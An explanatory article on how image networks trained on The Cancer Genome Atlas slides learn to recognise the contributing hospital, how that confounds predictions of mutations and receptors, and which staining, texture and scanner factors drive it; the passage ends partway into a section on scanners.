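# Predicting the contributing site from medical images: shortcut learning in datasets derived from The Cancer Genome Atlas

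## What is TCGA, and why does it matter which site supplied an image?

The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) is a public archive of tumour samples and their genetic analyses, clinical records and microscope images. Two US agencies, the National Cancer Institute and the National Human Genome Research Institute, began it in 2006. According to the National Cancer Institute's *The Cancer Genome Atlas Program (TCGA)* (2022), the programme analysed more than 20,000 samples of primary cancers and matching normal tissue covering 33 cancer types, and the data remain open to any researcher.

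TCGA was a genomics project, and the images were something of a by-product. They became valuable once neural networks could classify pictures, because a network needs thousands of labelled examples and TCGA provides a diagnosis, a list of mutations and often a survival time for each tumour. Zhang, Kang and colleagues argue in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) that no comparable public source combines diagnostic-quality slides, free redistribution and written reports. Researchers have used the slides to train networks that predict cancer type, mutations, gene expression and survival, and they often test those networks on TCGA too.

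The tumours came from well over a hundred institutions, and slides from different institutions look slightly different, so a network can learn to identify the institution from the image alone. This matters because the institutions sent different mixes of patients. A network that appears to recognise a mutation may partly be recognising the institution. TCGA calls a contributing institution a "tissue source site" (TSS), or "site" for short. Doctors also use "site" to mean the part of the body where a tumour grows.

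### From tumour to prediction

After a surgeon removes a tumour, a laboratory preserves the tissue, commonly in one of two ways. It can fix the tissue in formalin (a formaldehyde solution) and embed it in paraffin wax. Fixing preserves the shapes of cells well, and it is the routine method for diagnosis. The laboratory can also freeze the tissue, which is faster and preserves DNA and RNA better but distorts the cells.

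TCGA holds slides of both kinds because it needed tissue for two purposes. The genetic work required frozen samples, and a National Cancer Institute tissue-handling procedure describes specimens arriving from the sites either snap-frozen or in a compound that supports tissue for frozen cutting. Nationwide Children's Hospital's *site questionnaire* required each site to screen its tissue beforehand and send a slide cut from the top of the frozen specimen, with a pathology report. The archive also has "diagnostic" slides, which *Data Levels and Data Types* (2013) describes as the images the hospital used to diagnose the patient. *Pan-cancer diagnostic consensus through searching archival histopathology images using artificial intelligence* started with 30,072 TCGA slides and kept 29,120 after removing unusable ones. Of these, 17,425 were frozen sections and 11,579 were permanent sections, meaning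 sections of fixed tissue.

A technician cuts a section a few thousandths of a millimetre thick from the block, lays it on glass and stains it, because unstained tissue is almost transparent. The standard dyes are haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink (together, H&E). A scanner then photographs the whole slide through a microscope lens. *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* (2026) used sections 3 micrometres thick and scans of roughly 100,000 by 100,000 pixels. One such image would take up about 30 gigabytes uncompressed, so the software that stores it discards some fine detail.

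The same researchers scanned most of their own material on two known machines, but they did not know how laboratories had prepared the TCGA samples or which scanner models had made the images. Anyone who downloads the archive lacks much the same information, which makes it hard to correct for each laboratory's practices.

A whole-slide image is too large for a network to process at once, so researchers cut it into small squares called tiles or patches. A typical diagnostic slide yields tens of thousands of tiles at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels. The network converts each tile into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image, so that tiles the network treats as alike get similar lists. *Biased data, biased AI* (Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues, 2023), for example, used larger tiles of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, about 55 from each slide, and converted each into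 a list of 1,024 numbers. To get a prediction for the patient, researchers combine the tiles, sometimes by averaging their embeddings, and a classifier turns the result into a score such as "0.8 for a TP53 mutation".

Researchers often freeze the large network, meaning they stop adjusting it, and train only a small classifier on top for the new task. If the classifier is meant to reveal what information the embeddings contain, it is called a probe. Suppose a network has been trained only to distinguish cancer types. A researcher can train a probe on its embeddings of breast tumours to predict which tumours carry the oestrogen receptor, then test the probe on new patients. If the probe does well, the embeddings contain information about the receptor, even though the network was never trained to detect it. A researcher can check for information about the hospital in the same way, by training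 a probe to predict which hospital supplied each image.

The site is more of a worry in this procedure because the label usually belongs to the whole slide, and nobody has marked which tiles justify it. Some tiles may contain healthy tissue, as Dehkharghanian and colleagues acknowledge of their own sample, but a site's slightly bluer stain can affect every tile.

### Reading a barcode

Each sample in TCGA has a barcode that records where it came from. Zhang and colleagues give the example TCGA-BH-A0BS-01Z-00-DX1, which breaks down as follows.

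| Part | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| TCGA | The project |
| BH | The TSS code: one institution's samples of one cancer type, here breast cancer |
| A0BS | The case, which corresponds to a single patient |
| 01Z-00-DX1 | The slide: a solid tumour (01), then the places for vial (Z) and portion (00), then the first diagnostic slide (DX1) |

The barcode of a second diagnostic slide from the same woman would end in DX2. Frozen slides use TS, BS or MS instead, which stand for top, bottom and middle slides, according to *TCGA Barcode* from the Genomic Data Commons (GDC), the US portal that now distributes the data. The barcode makes it easy to sort slides by patient or by source, and most work on site effects depends on it.

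The two characters after "TCGA" are the TSS code, which identifies both an institution and a cancer type. Code 02 means glioblastoma, a brain tumour, from the MD Anderson Cancer Center. Christiana Healthcare, a hospital system in Delaware, has the code A7 for its breast cancers and, according to a forum reply to Learner in *how can I understand the barcode in TCGA*, 41 for its glioblastomas. A classifier could therefore greatly narrow down a slide's TSS code by recognising the organ, since no brain tumour has the code A7. To test whether images reveal the institution, researchers have to merge the codes that belong to each institution or stay within a single cancer type.

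A site also does not always correspond to one laboratory. A 2010 National Cancer Institute contract with the tissue company Asterand, reproduced on Grantome, lists the sources up to then as dozens of sites around the world, including hospitals, universities and "commercial companies with biorepositories" (stores of preserved tissue). Companies such as Asterand, Indivumed, ILSbio and Cureline appear in TCGA as sites. Such companies commonly obtain tissue from several hospitals, so the slides under one company's name may have passed through several laboratories, each with its own stains and routines, and the barcode does not record which laboratory handled a slide.

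### Who sent what

Dehkharghanian and colleagues counted 8,579 fixed, H&E-stained slides from 141 sites. Twenty-four sites each supplied more than 1% of the slides, and together they supplied over 74%. Fifty-seven sites supplied slides of only one type of cancer, though the true number may be slightly lower because institution names are spelled inconsistently in the archive and some related institutions are counted separately, for example Emory University and its Winship Cancer Institute.

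Sites that contributed many slides did not always cover many cancer types. Among the 24 large contributors, the University of North Carolina supplied slides for 24 cancer types and the Walter Reed medical centre for just one. The site is therefore a strong hint for a network learning to tell cancer types apart, and for slides from Walter Reed it is enough to identify the type.

Working within one cancer type removes that hint but leaves others. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, compared the patients whom different sites had contributed, using sites with at least 20 slides. In breast cancer, the differences between sites were larger than chance would explain for every characteristic on their list. These included:

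- ancestry, age and the other demographic variables
- whether the tumour carried the oestrogen, progesterone and HER2 receptors, which guide treatment
- whether the gene TP53, which normally restrains tumour growth, had a mutation
- whether the disease had progressed within three years

Disease stage differed by site in all six cancer types that Howard and colleagues examined, not just in breast cancer. In head and neck cancer, the rate of infection with human papillomavirus, which causes some of those tumours, also differed by site.

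Some of this is expected, since a cancer centre in Poland and one in North Carolina treat different populations, and specialist centres attract harder cases. But the cases a site contributed to TCGA are not a representative sample of its patients. Sites often used tissue already in storage, and the Asterand contract specified at least 100 milligrams of tissue, with at least 70% tumour nuclei and little dead tissue. Small or early tumours may not meet those requirements.

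The survival figures need particular care because Howard and colleagues had a three-year outcome for only 458 breast cancer patients, compared with TP53 results for 1,004. ILSbio and Christiana were the only sites where the disease had progressed within three years in most patients with a known outcome. Those sites might have had sicker patients or short follow-up. A woman whose disease progresses after one year has a known outcome immediately, but a woman who stays well has one only if somebody checks on her for the full three years. A site that lost touch with its patients early would therefore seem to have had mostly bad results. Either explanation has the same effect on a network in training, because most slides from those two sites are labeled "progressed".

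### How a site can pass for a disease

A network can predict a label such as receptor status from an image in two ways. It can detect how the receptor, or the biology that goes with it, changes the look of cells. It can also recognise the site that supplied the image, because a site's laboratory methods and equipment affect how its images look. If that site contributed an unusually high or low share of patients with the receptor, recognising it helps the network predict the label more accurately than chance, even if the network has learned nothing about the receptor.

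A network can use this shortcut only if sites differ both in how their slides look, for example because of staining, and in the proportion of receptor-positive tumours they sent. Without the first difference the network could not identify the site, and without the second, identifying the site would not help predict receptor status.

The contributing site is a confounder, a variable associated with both the image and the label that can make one seem to predict the other. A cue that a network learns because of a confounder is called a shortcut. It works in the dataset but fails wherever the association is absent. Howard and colleagues give the example of a network trained to tell wolves from huskies. More of the wolves had been photographed in snow, and the network used the snow to identify them, so it would classify a husky in a snowy garden as a wolf. Here the setting of the photograph is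 the confounder and the white background is the shortcut.

The usual safeguards against overoptimistic results do not detect this problem. In cross-validation, researchers divide the patients into groups called folds, train the network on all but one, test it on the one they left out, and repeat until each fold has served as the test. With 300 patients and three folds, each round uses 200 patients for training and the other 100 for testing. This reveals whether the network has merely memorised individual patients. But if the division is random, patients from every large site will normally be in both the training and the test folds, so a site-specific cue works as well in the test as it did in training.

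Researchers most often report performance on such tests as the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two receptor-positive tumours score 0.9 and 0.4, and two negative ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The positive tumour scores higher in three of the four positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

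An invented case shows how much the site can contribute on its own. Hospital A sends 100 slides, 80 of them receptor-positive, and hospital B sends 100, of which 40 are positive. A network recognises the two hospitals perfectly and nothing else, and gives every slide from A the same high score and every slide from B the same low one. There are 120 positive and 80 negative slides, which makes 9,600 pairs:

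- In 4,800 pairs the positive slide is from A and the negative one from B, and the network ranks them correctly.
- In 800 pairs it is the other way round, and the network is wrong.
- In 4,000 pairs both slides are from the same hospital, and they tie.

The AUROC is (4,800 + 2,000) / 9,600, or about 0.71. Readers of a publication could mistake this for a moderately successful test for the receptor. Within either hospital, the same network would score exactly 0.5, and at a third hospital it would have no basis for predicting receptor status.

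The differences between sites' slides may not all be laboratory artefacts. Howard and colleagues point out that patients at different centres differ biologically, and that some of these differences will be visible in the tissue. A network that picks up a real feature of the tumours could mislead in the same way if that feature accompanies the outcome only at certain sites.

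## How accurately can a network name the site that supplied a slide?

A network can name the site far more often than chance, and in some tests it is almost never wrong. Published results range from about 50% accuracy to an AUROC of 0.998, largely because researchers used different measures and tested different groups of sites.

Later work mostly starts from two studies. In *The Impact of Digital Histopathology Batch Effect on Deep Learning Model Accuracy* (December 2020, revised July 2021), Howard, Dolezal and colleagues trained a network to recognise sites. In May 2023, Dehkharghanian and colleagues showed that the network need not be trained for this task, because a small classifier could identify the site from the embeddings of networks trained for other purposes.

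### Training a network to recognise sites

Howard and colleagues ran separate tests on six of the cancer types with the most slides in TCGA: breast, colorectal, clear cell kidney, head and neck, and the two main types of lung cancer (adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma). A pathologist outlined the tumour on every slide so that ink marks and similar clues would not reveal the site, and software cut the outlined area into tiles about 0.3 millimetres across. The network was Xception, a standard design for classifying images, already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The researchers trained it further on the tiles, using the site as the label.

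The test used threefold cross-validation with slides from every site in every fold, so the network was always tested on new slides from sites it was trained on. This was necessary because a network cannot name a site that is missing from its training data.

An AUROC compares two classes, so when there are many sites, researchers usually calculate it one-versus-rest. They treat the slides from one site as positive and all the others as negative, repeat this for each site, and average the results. The averages ranged from 0.964 for squamous lung cancer (463 patients or slides) to 0.998 for clear cell kidney cancer (508). The 2020 version had a nearly identical range, with head and neck cancer lowest at 0.966. Standard methods of evening out the colours reduced the averages somewhat, but they stayed above 0.85 for every cancer.

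A high AUROC doesn't measure the share of slides that the network would assign to the right site. Suppose 10 of 500 slides come from one hospital. The network ranks all 500 by their score for that hospital, and ten slides from other hospitals come first, followed by the hospital's own 10 and then the remaining 480. Each of the hospital's slides ranks above 480 of the 490 others, so the AUROC is 0.98. When a site supplies few slides, a few errors can make all of the network's top choices wrong while barely lowering the AUROC.

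### Finding the site in networks trained for other tasks

Dehkharghanian and colleagues compared two networks with the same architecture. DenseNet121 was trained on ImageNet, without any tissue slides. KimiaNet was trained to distinguish 30 cancer types in TCGA slides. Neither was given site information. The researchers froze both networks, computed embeddings for the tiles from each slide, and trained a probe, here a small classifier with two hidden layers, to predict the site from these embeddings.

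The researchers used about 90% of the slides for training and the rest for testing, and repeated this 30 times with different random splits. The 619 patients with more than one slide appeared only in the training data. Otherwise, the classifier might have got a test slide's site right because it had trained on another slide from the same tumour.

The 24 largest contributors went into one test, and the 117 smaller sites into another. The average accuracies were:

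| Sites in the test | DenseNet121 | KimiaNet |
|---|---|---|
| 24 large sites | 70% | 86% |
| 117 small sites | 53% | 75% |

Secondary accounts can misreport these figures. For example, *Investigation on potential bias factors in histopathology datasets* (Kheiri, Rahnamayan and colleagues, 2025) gives KimiaNet's accuracy on the large sites as nearly 70%, which was DenseNet's accuracy.

The results for the small sites look worse, but the task was much harder. Picking at random among 24 sites gives the right answer about 4% of the time, and among 117 sites less than 1%. The small sites also had fewer than 20 slides each on average, so the classifier had little to learn from. An accuracy of 53% in those conditions is arguably more surprising than 70% for the large sites. (An AUROC has no such dependence on the number of sites, since guessing always gives 0.5.)

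The averages also conceal big differences between sites. Dehkharghanian and colleagues report these as F1 scores, which combine two quantities. Precision is the share of slides assigned to a site that really came from it, and recall is the share of the site's slides that the classifier found. If a site has 20 slides in the test and the classifier names it 25 times, 15 of them correctly, precision is 0.6 and recall is 0.75. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.67. A perfect classifier scores 1. Some of the scores for the large sites were:

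| Site | Cancer types supplied | F1, DenseNet121 | F1, KimiaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indivumed | 8 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Memorial Sloan Kettering | 18 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Case Western | 2 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| University Health Network | 7 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Walter Reed | 1 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Christiana Healthcare | 17 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Henry Ford Hospital | 2 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Emory University | 5 | 0.24 | 0.41 |

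Even a network trained only on everyday photographs can almost always identify the site of an Indivumed slide, while Emory slides are hard for either network to place. Because accuracy varies by site, anyone who wants to know whether site could distort a particular result needs the figures for the sites in that dataset, as well as the average.

The ranking of sites can also change with the test. Christiana has a middling score with the 2023 classifier, but it stood out most clearly of all the sites when Howard and colleagues mapped how their breast cancer network grouped the slides. Their network was trained directly on site labels and used only breast cancer slides, whereas the 2023 classifier had to identify Christiana across 17 cancer types from embeddings made for other purposes. Either difference might explain the discrepancy.

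### How much of KimiaNet's lead is real?

KimiaNet's advantage over DenseNet121 in the 2023 study suggests that a network can pick up the site while learning to classify cancer. Whether KimiaNet then relies on the site to name the cancer is a separate question. However, KimiaNet had probably already trained on about four in five of the study's test slides, which complicates the comparison. *Bias reduction in representation of histopathology images using deep feature selection* (Asilian Bidgoli, Rahnamayan and colleagues, 2022) gives the split behind KimiaNet's training as 7,126 slides for training, 741 for validation and 744 for testing. The 2023 study drew its test slides at random from almost the same collection.

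KimiaNet had been trained to predict the cancer types of those slides, not their sites, so the test didn't reuse labels KimiaNet had been trained on. But networks usually separate categories more clearly on slides from their training set than on new ones. An unusually clear separation of cancer types would help a classifier guess the site, because different sites sent different cancers.

Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues had avoided the problem by testing on slides outside KimiaNet's training set. They sorted the cancers into groups by organ, such as brain or lung, and within each of nine groups trained a simple linear classifier to predict the contributing site from a slide's average embedding. Accuracy averaged 74.9% with KimiaNet and 69.0% with DenseNet121. KimiaNet was much more accurate for the lung group (81.5% against 63.9%), but DenseNet121 was more accurate for the gastrointestinal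 group and the combined prostate and testis group.

The tests were small, with 28 to 123 slides per group, and the classifier was different, so the narrower gap can't be attributed to the training slides alone. Still, the DenseNet121 result seems the more reliable of the two, because that network wasn't trained on any TCGA slides and scored near 70% both times.

### Could the network be recognising the organ?

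A classifier tested on many cancer types at once can narrow down the site by recognising the organ, as with the TSS codes described earlier. This could help a great deal among the 117 small sites, because 56 of them supplied only one type of cancer.

A network can score well at naming the hospital by recognising the organ alone, without detecting any differences in how hospitals prepare slides. Suppose ten hospitals, grouped in five pairs, send equal numbers of slides, and each pair sends cancers of a different organ. A network that recognises the organ perfectly but cannot tell the hospitals in a pair apart names the right hospital half the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Its one-versus-rest AUROC is 0.94. A slide from hospital A scores higher for A than slides from the eight hospitals that sent other cancers, and ties with slides from the one that sent the same cancer, so the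 AUROC is (8 + 0.5) / 9.

Kheiri and colleagues trained EfficientNet to distinguish the two main types of lung cancer, using slide tiles from Asterand and Prince Charles Hospital, and then tried to identify the site from the network's embeddings. When both sites supplied equal amounts of both cancers, the site accuracy was 66%, where guessing would give 50%. It rose to 95% when all the squamous cancers came from Asterand and all the adenocarcinomas from Prince Charles, and the accuracy for cancer type was also 95%.

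In the second version, cancer type and site matched one to one, so the network could have reached 95% by recognising either. The 66% is more informative. However, the researchers cut each tile into 25 smaller squares and divided the squares at random between training and testing, so pieces of the same tile could end up in both sets. This may have made both tasks easier than they would be with new slides.

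The F1 scores above are some evidence against the organ explanation. If the network identified sites mainly by recognising the organ, the sites that supplied the fewest cancer types should be the easiest to identify. DenseNet121 scores 0.54 for Walter Reed, which supplied one cancer type, and 0.32 for Henry Ford, which supplied two, but 0.82 for Memorial Sloan Kettering, which supplied 18. This comparison is only suggestive because sites also differ in other ways, such as how many slides they sent.

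A better answer is to stay within one cancer type. If every slide in the test shows a squamous lung cancer, recognising squamous lung cancer is no help in choosing between the sites, and the organ-recognising network in the example above would drop from 0.94 to 0.5. Howard and colleagues had done exactly this from the start. Since they trained and tested separately for each cancer, differences between organs cannot have produced their AUROCs of 0.964 and above. (Colorectal cancer is a slight exception, as they pooled tumours of the colon and the rectum.)

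*Deep feature batch correction using ComBat for machine learning* found much the same with a different set-up. Its models predicted the site within colon cancer and within stomach cancer, with an AUROC above 0.95 for all three networks used to compute embeddings. *Sources of Batch Effects in Histopathology* reports that the problem may also extend to newer models pretrained on very large collections of tissue images.

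Dehkharghanian and colleagues repeated their comparison within each of the 30 cancer types. The classifier was more accurate with KimiaNet's embeddings than with DenseNet121's in every type, by 1 to 25 percentage points and by 14 on average. The concern about KimiaNet's training slides still applies, but information about the organ cannot explain the higher accuracy within a single cancer type.

For squamous lung cancer, they also tested how much of KimiaNet's training was needed to produce its lead over DenseNet121. They added a version in which only the last block of layers was trained on TCGA and the earlier layers kept their ImageNet weights. Researchers often adapt networks this way because it takes less computing power. Site prediction was 65% accurate with DenseNet121, 76% with the partly trained version and 78% with the full KimiaNet. Most of the increase came from training the last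 block, so a team that adapts only the end of an existing network can't assume that it has avoided the problem.

Results for squamous lung cancer also show how misleading it is to compare an accuracy with an AUROC. Using slides from the same archive, Howard and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.964, and Dehkharghanian and colleagues reported an accuracy of 65% to 78%. A network trained directly on sites should do better than a probe on frozen embeddings, but the choice of measure alone could account for much of the apparent gap.

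### Could it be recognising the patients?

Patients with the same cancer type can still differ from site to site, and a network might in principle guess the site from visible signs of those differences. For instance, one hospital might have sent more advanced tumours.

Howard and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the site from patients' clinical characteristics, without any images. Its average AUROC was 0.623, well below the results with images. It did best in colorectal cancer, at 0.781. In squamous lung cancer it scored only 0.511, barely better than guessing, while a network using images reached 0.964.

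That is strong evidence that the patients' recorded characteristics do not explain site prediction, at least in squamous lung cancer. Unrecorded differences could still contribute. For example, tumours from two hospitals might contain different amounts of scar tissue, which a network could detect even though the clinical table does not include it. A high AUROC for site therefore shows that the slides differ by site, but not how much of the difference arose in the laboratory.

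### Similar slides tend to come from the same site

A successful probe doesn't show how prominent information about the site is in the embeddings. Dehkharghanian and colleagues ran another experiment relevant to this question, without training a site classifier.

The experiment concerned image search, a tool meant to help pathologists find earlier cases that resemble the one under the microscope. The software compares the embeddings of a new slide with those of every slide in the archive and returns the closest matches. To measure the distance between two slides, the researchers matched each tile of the first to the most similar tile in the second and took the median of the distances between matched tiles. They searched only among slides with the same diagnosis, so the organ could not influence the result.

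In one study, researchers searched a collection of 40 prostate cancer slides, 10 of them from the University of Pittsburgh, for the five closest matches to each Pittsburgh slide. Of the 50 matches, 43 also came from Pittsburgh. The researchers expected about 10 if the site had no influence, though a stricter count gives between 11 and 12, since 9 of the 39 other slides were from Pittsburgh. They ran the same search for the three largest contributors in each of six cancer types, and most of these sites had more than four times as many same-site matches as expected.

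The contributing site strongly influences which slides KimiaNet's embeddings place close together, and therefore which slides the search tool returns. A pathologist in Pittsburgh who searched for similar prostate cancers would mostly get cases from Pittsburgh, even if a better match for the tumour existed elsewhere. The sample had only 10 Pittsburgh slides, and those tumours may have had something medically in common, but most of the other sites showed a similar result.

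The prostate experiment compared whole slides. Kheiri and colleagues found that comparing single tiles can greatly exaggerate how accurately a network identifies the site. They used KimiaNet embeddings of tiles from 593 slides and 38 sites, and predicted each tile's site from its nearest neighbours among all the other tiles. The accuracy was 96%, averaged over the sites so that large ones did not dominate. But each slide had supplied about 150 tiles, and a tile's nearest neighbours are often other tiles from the same slide, and therefore from the same site.

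Excluding tiles from the same slide reduced site accuracy to 48%. Accuracy was 62% when the neighbours came from the training slides instead, which included none of the test slides. Accuracy for cancer type also fell, from 99% to 66%, so the inflation was not limited to sites. Even 48% is about 18 times the accuracy of random guessing among 38 sites. But half of the original figure had come from recognising the individual slide, so when a reported site accuracy is in the high nineties, it is worth checking whether tiles from one slide could appear on both sides of the comparison.

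## What in the image gives the site away?

Staining is the best-supported cause, though probably not the only one. Slides from different sites differ in colour, and slightly altering the colour of a group of slides is enough to make them identifiable. But networks can often still identify the site from greyscale images, and researchers have tested some of the other possible causes only indirectly or not at all.

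Differences between sites can arise at every step from the operating theatre to the image file. Genomics England, the UK government's genomics company, lists how laboratories fix tissue, their staining reagents and protocols, the slide materials, and the scanner's type and settings. The patients may differ too. Many of these causes look alike in the finished image. A slide may look dark because it spent longer in the dye, because the section is thick, or because the scanner records slightly darker images.

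### Measuring colour and texture

Howard and colleagues trained networks on the images and also measured the images directly. They shrank each slide image until one pixel covered 5 micrometres, somewhat less than the width of a typical cell nucleus, and calculated two kinds of statistics.

First-order statistics describe pixel values regardless of position. The researchers calculated the mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis (which describe the shape of the distribution) and entropy (which measures how varied the values are) for the red, green and blue channels. A pinker stain or a brighter scan would change some of these.

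Second-order statistics describe how each pixel relates to its neighbours, so they measure texture. A chessboard and a flag that is half black and half white have the same first-order statistics but very different textures. The usual texture measures are named after Robert Haralick, who proposed them with two colleagues in 1973. They are calculated from a grey-level co-occurrence matrix, P, whose entry P(i, j) is the share of neighbouring pixel pairs where the first pixel has grey level i and the second has grey level j.

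One of these measures is the angular second moment (ASM), the sum of the squares of all the entries:

ASM = Σ P(i, j)²

(Readers who look up the formula in Howard and colleagues will find it under the misprint "angular smooth momentum".)

Take an image of nine pixels with three grey levels: 0 for dark, 1 for medium and 2 for pale. Its rows are 0 0 1, then 0 0 1 again, then 2 2 2. Reading each row from left to right gives six pairs of neighbours: 0-0 twice, 0-1 twice and 2-2 twice. The matrix is:

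| First pixel | Second pixel 0 | Second pixel 1 | Second pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

The ASM is 3 × (1/3)², or 0.33. A uniform image would score 1, and an image in which all six pairs were different would score 0.17, so high values indicate smooth or repetitive images. Howard and colleagues used 256 grey levels and averaged the results over four directions.

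The researchers compared sites using the F-statistic, which divides the variation between the sites' averages by the variation among slides from the same site. It would be around 1 if the sites did not differ. In 888 breast cancer slides from 14 sites, every colour and texture measure differed between sites, and texture differed more than colour. Even after the researchers evened out the stains, every texture measure still had a higher F-statistic than any colour measure. The angular second moment (ASM), a texture measure, varied most between sites in every cancer type except the squamous cancers of the lung and of the head and neck.

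The ASM also depends on the stain, so differences in it don't show that staining matters less than something else that affects texture. If a weaker stain made the two darker greys in the example indistinguishable, four of the six pairs would be 0-0 and two would be 2-2, and the ASM would rise from 0.33 to 0.56 although the tissue was the same. If every pixel instead became one level brighter, the pairs would be 1-1, 1-2 and 3-3, and the ASM would stay at 0.33. A correction that mostly shifts colours could therefore leave a stain-related difference in texture unchanged.

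Texture can also vary for reasons unrelated to staining, such as how densely tumour cells are packed. Fine scanner noise is a less likely explanation for these results, because shrinking the slide images so much would have averaged out most of it.

### How much of the signature is colour?

Howard and colleagues mapped how their breast cancer network arranged the slides and found a gradient from tiles dominated by blue haematoxylin to tiles dominated by pink eosin. Because the network had learned to identify sites, this suggests that the balance between the two dyes helped it do so. Standardising the stains made the gradient less clear, but the slides from Christiana Healthcare still stood apart, either because some trace of their stain remained or because they differed in some other way.

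Dehkharghanian and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why both of their networks identified slides from the tissue company Indivumed almost perfectly. The company's slides have a purplish stain whatever the organ or cancer type. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't recolour the slides to see whether they became harder to identify.

Kheiri and colleagues found that tiles from the same slide resembled each other enough to inflate the accuracy of site prediction. They mapped the tiles back onto their slides to see whether the misleading ones came from particular places, but found no pattern. They suspected that colour made the tiles alike, because it is similar across a whole slide.

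In one study, researchers trained EfficientNet to distinguish two types of lung cancer in slides from three sites, then used its embeddings to predict the site. Next they multiplied each colour channel by a random factor between 0.75 and 1, converted the images to greyscale and retrained the network. For comparison, they also standardised the stains in two established ways, each followed by conversion to greyscale. Reinhard normalisation matches the average and spread of each colour channel to a reference, and an optical density transformation converts brightness into a measure of how much light the tissue absorbed.

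| Images | Site accuracy | Cancer type accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original colour | 59% | 77% |
| Random factors, then greyscale | 50% | 74% |
| Reinhard, then greyscale | 48% | 71% |
| Optical density, then greyscale | 61% | 66% |

Guessing among three sites would be right 33% of the time. The random factors therefore removed about a third of the network's advantage over guessing, but only slightly reduced its accuracy on cancer type. Kheiri and colleagues conclude that the network had been using site-specific colour as a shortcut.

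The optical density result complicates this conclusion, because those images also had no colour, yet site accuracy was slightly higher than with the originals. Removing colour is evidently not enough to hide the site, and Howard and colleagues' network also predicted sites well from greyscale images. The random factors also disturbed the brightness of the images, which may have contributed to the drop in accuracy. A strong stain is still dark in greyscale, so staining could still be the main cause even though hue accounts for only part of the signature.

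The experiment was small, and it probably shares the weakness of the researchers' two-site test, in which pieces of one tile could end up in both the training and test sets.

### Staining and scanning the same tissue again

In all these comparisons, slides from different sites also came from different patients. Researchers can remove the difference between patients by cutting neighbouring sections from one tissue block and treating each section differently.

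In *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology*, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) used PLISM, a public collection covering 46 types of human tissue. They selected 11 staining conditions and seven slide scanners, which gave 77 combinations, each with images of the same 3,417 tissue patches.

Each dye absorbs a particular mix of red, green and blue light, which can be drawn as an arrow in three dimensions. The angle between the arrows for haematoxylin and eosin shows how distinct the two colours are. In one study, this angle varied about twice as much between staining conditions as between scanners, with average standard deviations of 3.7 and 1.9 degrees. But the apparent strength of the dyes varied slightly more between scanners than between staining conditions, with standard deviations of 0.56 and 0.47 for haematoxylin and 0.28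 and 0.25 for eosin.

The scanner can therefore change how strong a stain looks about as much as the staining does, but the staining affects colour more than the scanner does. This balance depends on the staining conditions in the collection. Its creators designed some conditions to give more distinct colours, and Schoenpflug and colleagues left out two that involved leaving tissue in haematoxylin overnight. Hospitals' routines may vary more or less than these conditions do.

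The conditions in PLISM with more distinct colours generally had weaker stains. The dataset also includes records of how each slide was prepared, but Schoenpflug and colleagues couldn't consistently trace this pattern to the haematoxylin formula, the time in the dye or the number of dehydration steps. Several factors probably act together.

Networks respond to differences in staining even when the tissue is identical. The same researchers digitally recoloured slides from 738 patients with colorectal cancer to imitate four of the staining conditions. They ran 306 models that predict microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair. Each model's AUROC varied by between 0.007 and 0.079 across the versions of the slides.

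*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology* (Chai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used slides stained in 30 British hospital laboratories. The team chose one case for each of 14 types of soft-tissue tumour and lookalike, cut 30 serial sections from each block and sent one to each hospital, which stained it by its usual methods. They then scanned the returned slides on three scanners from different manufacturers. To study scanners alone, they also scanned eight slides of each type, all stained at one hospital, on the same three machines.

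This design would be ideal for studying site signatures, because a network could not use differences between patients to identify the hospital. Chai and colleagues used it to study diagnosis instead. They trained models on slides stained at a single hospital, then tested them on other slides from that hospital and on a separate set from more than 70 hospitals. All of these slides were scanned on the same make of scanner. Average accuracy across the 14 diagnoses fell from 82% to 47% for a standard network, and from 94% to 84% for UNI-v2, a large network pretrained on tissue images.

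A change of scanner manufacturer can't explain these drops. But the separate set came from different patients, and the hospitals may also have fixed and cut the tissue differently, so the drops don't isolate the effect of staining.

### Fixation and section thickness

Restaining experiments don't test the effect of fixation, because sections from one block were all fixed together. The difference between frozen and formalin-fixed tissue is easy to see, but it cannot explain Dehkharghanian and colleagues' results, since they used only fixed slides. Fixed tissue can still vary, for example in how long it spent in formalin, and none of the experiments above isolates the effect of that variation.

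Section thickness is another untested candidate, and it is easy to confuse with staining. Under the Beer-Lambert law, which Schoenpflug and colleagues used to separate the dyes, the light that gets through a dyed material falls exponentially with its thickness. Chai and colleagues cut sections of 4 micrometres, whereas *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* used 3. If a section of 3 micrometres lets through 50% of the light, one of 4 micrometres with the same concentration of dye lets through 0.5^(4/3), or about 40%, so it would look more heavily stained. A site that usually cut thicker sections could therefore be recognisable even if its staining was the same as other sites'. Without records of how each laboratory prepared its slides, users of TCGA cannot tell differences in thickness from differences in staining.

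### Who scanned the slides?

Scanners affect how a slide looks, but they can reveal the contributing site only if slides from different sites were scanned on different scanners or with different settings. Whether that happened depends partly on who scanned the slides, and published accounts disagree on this.

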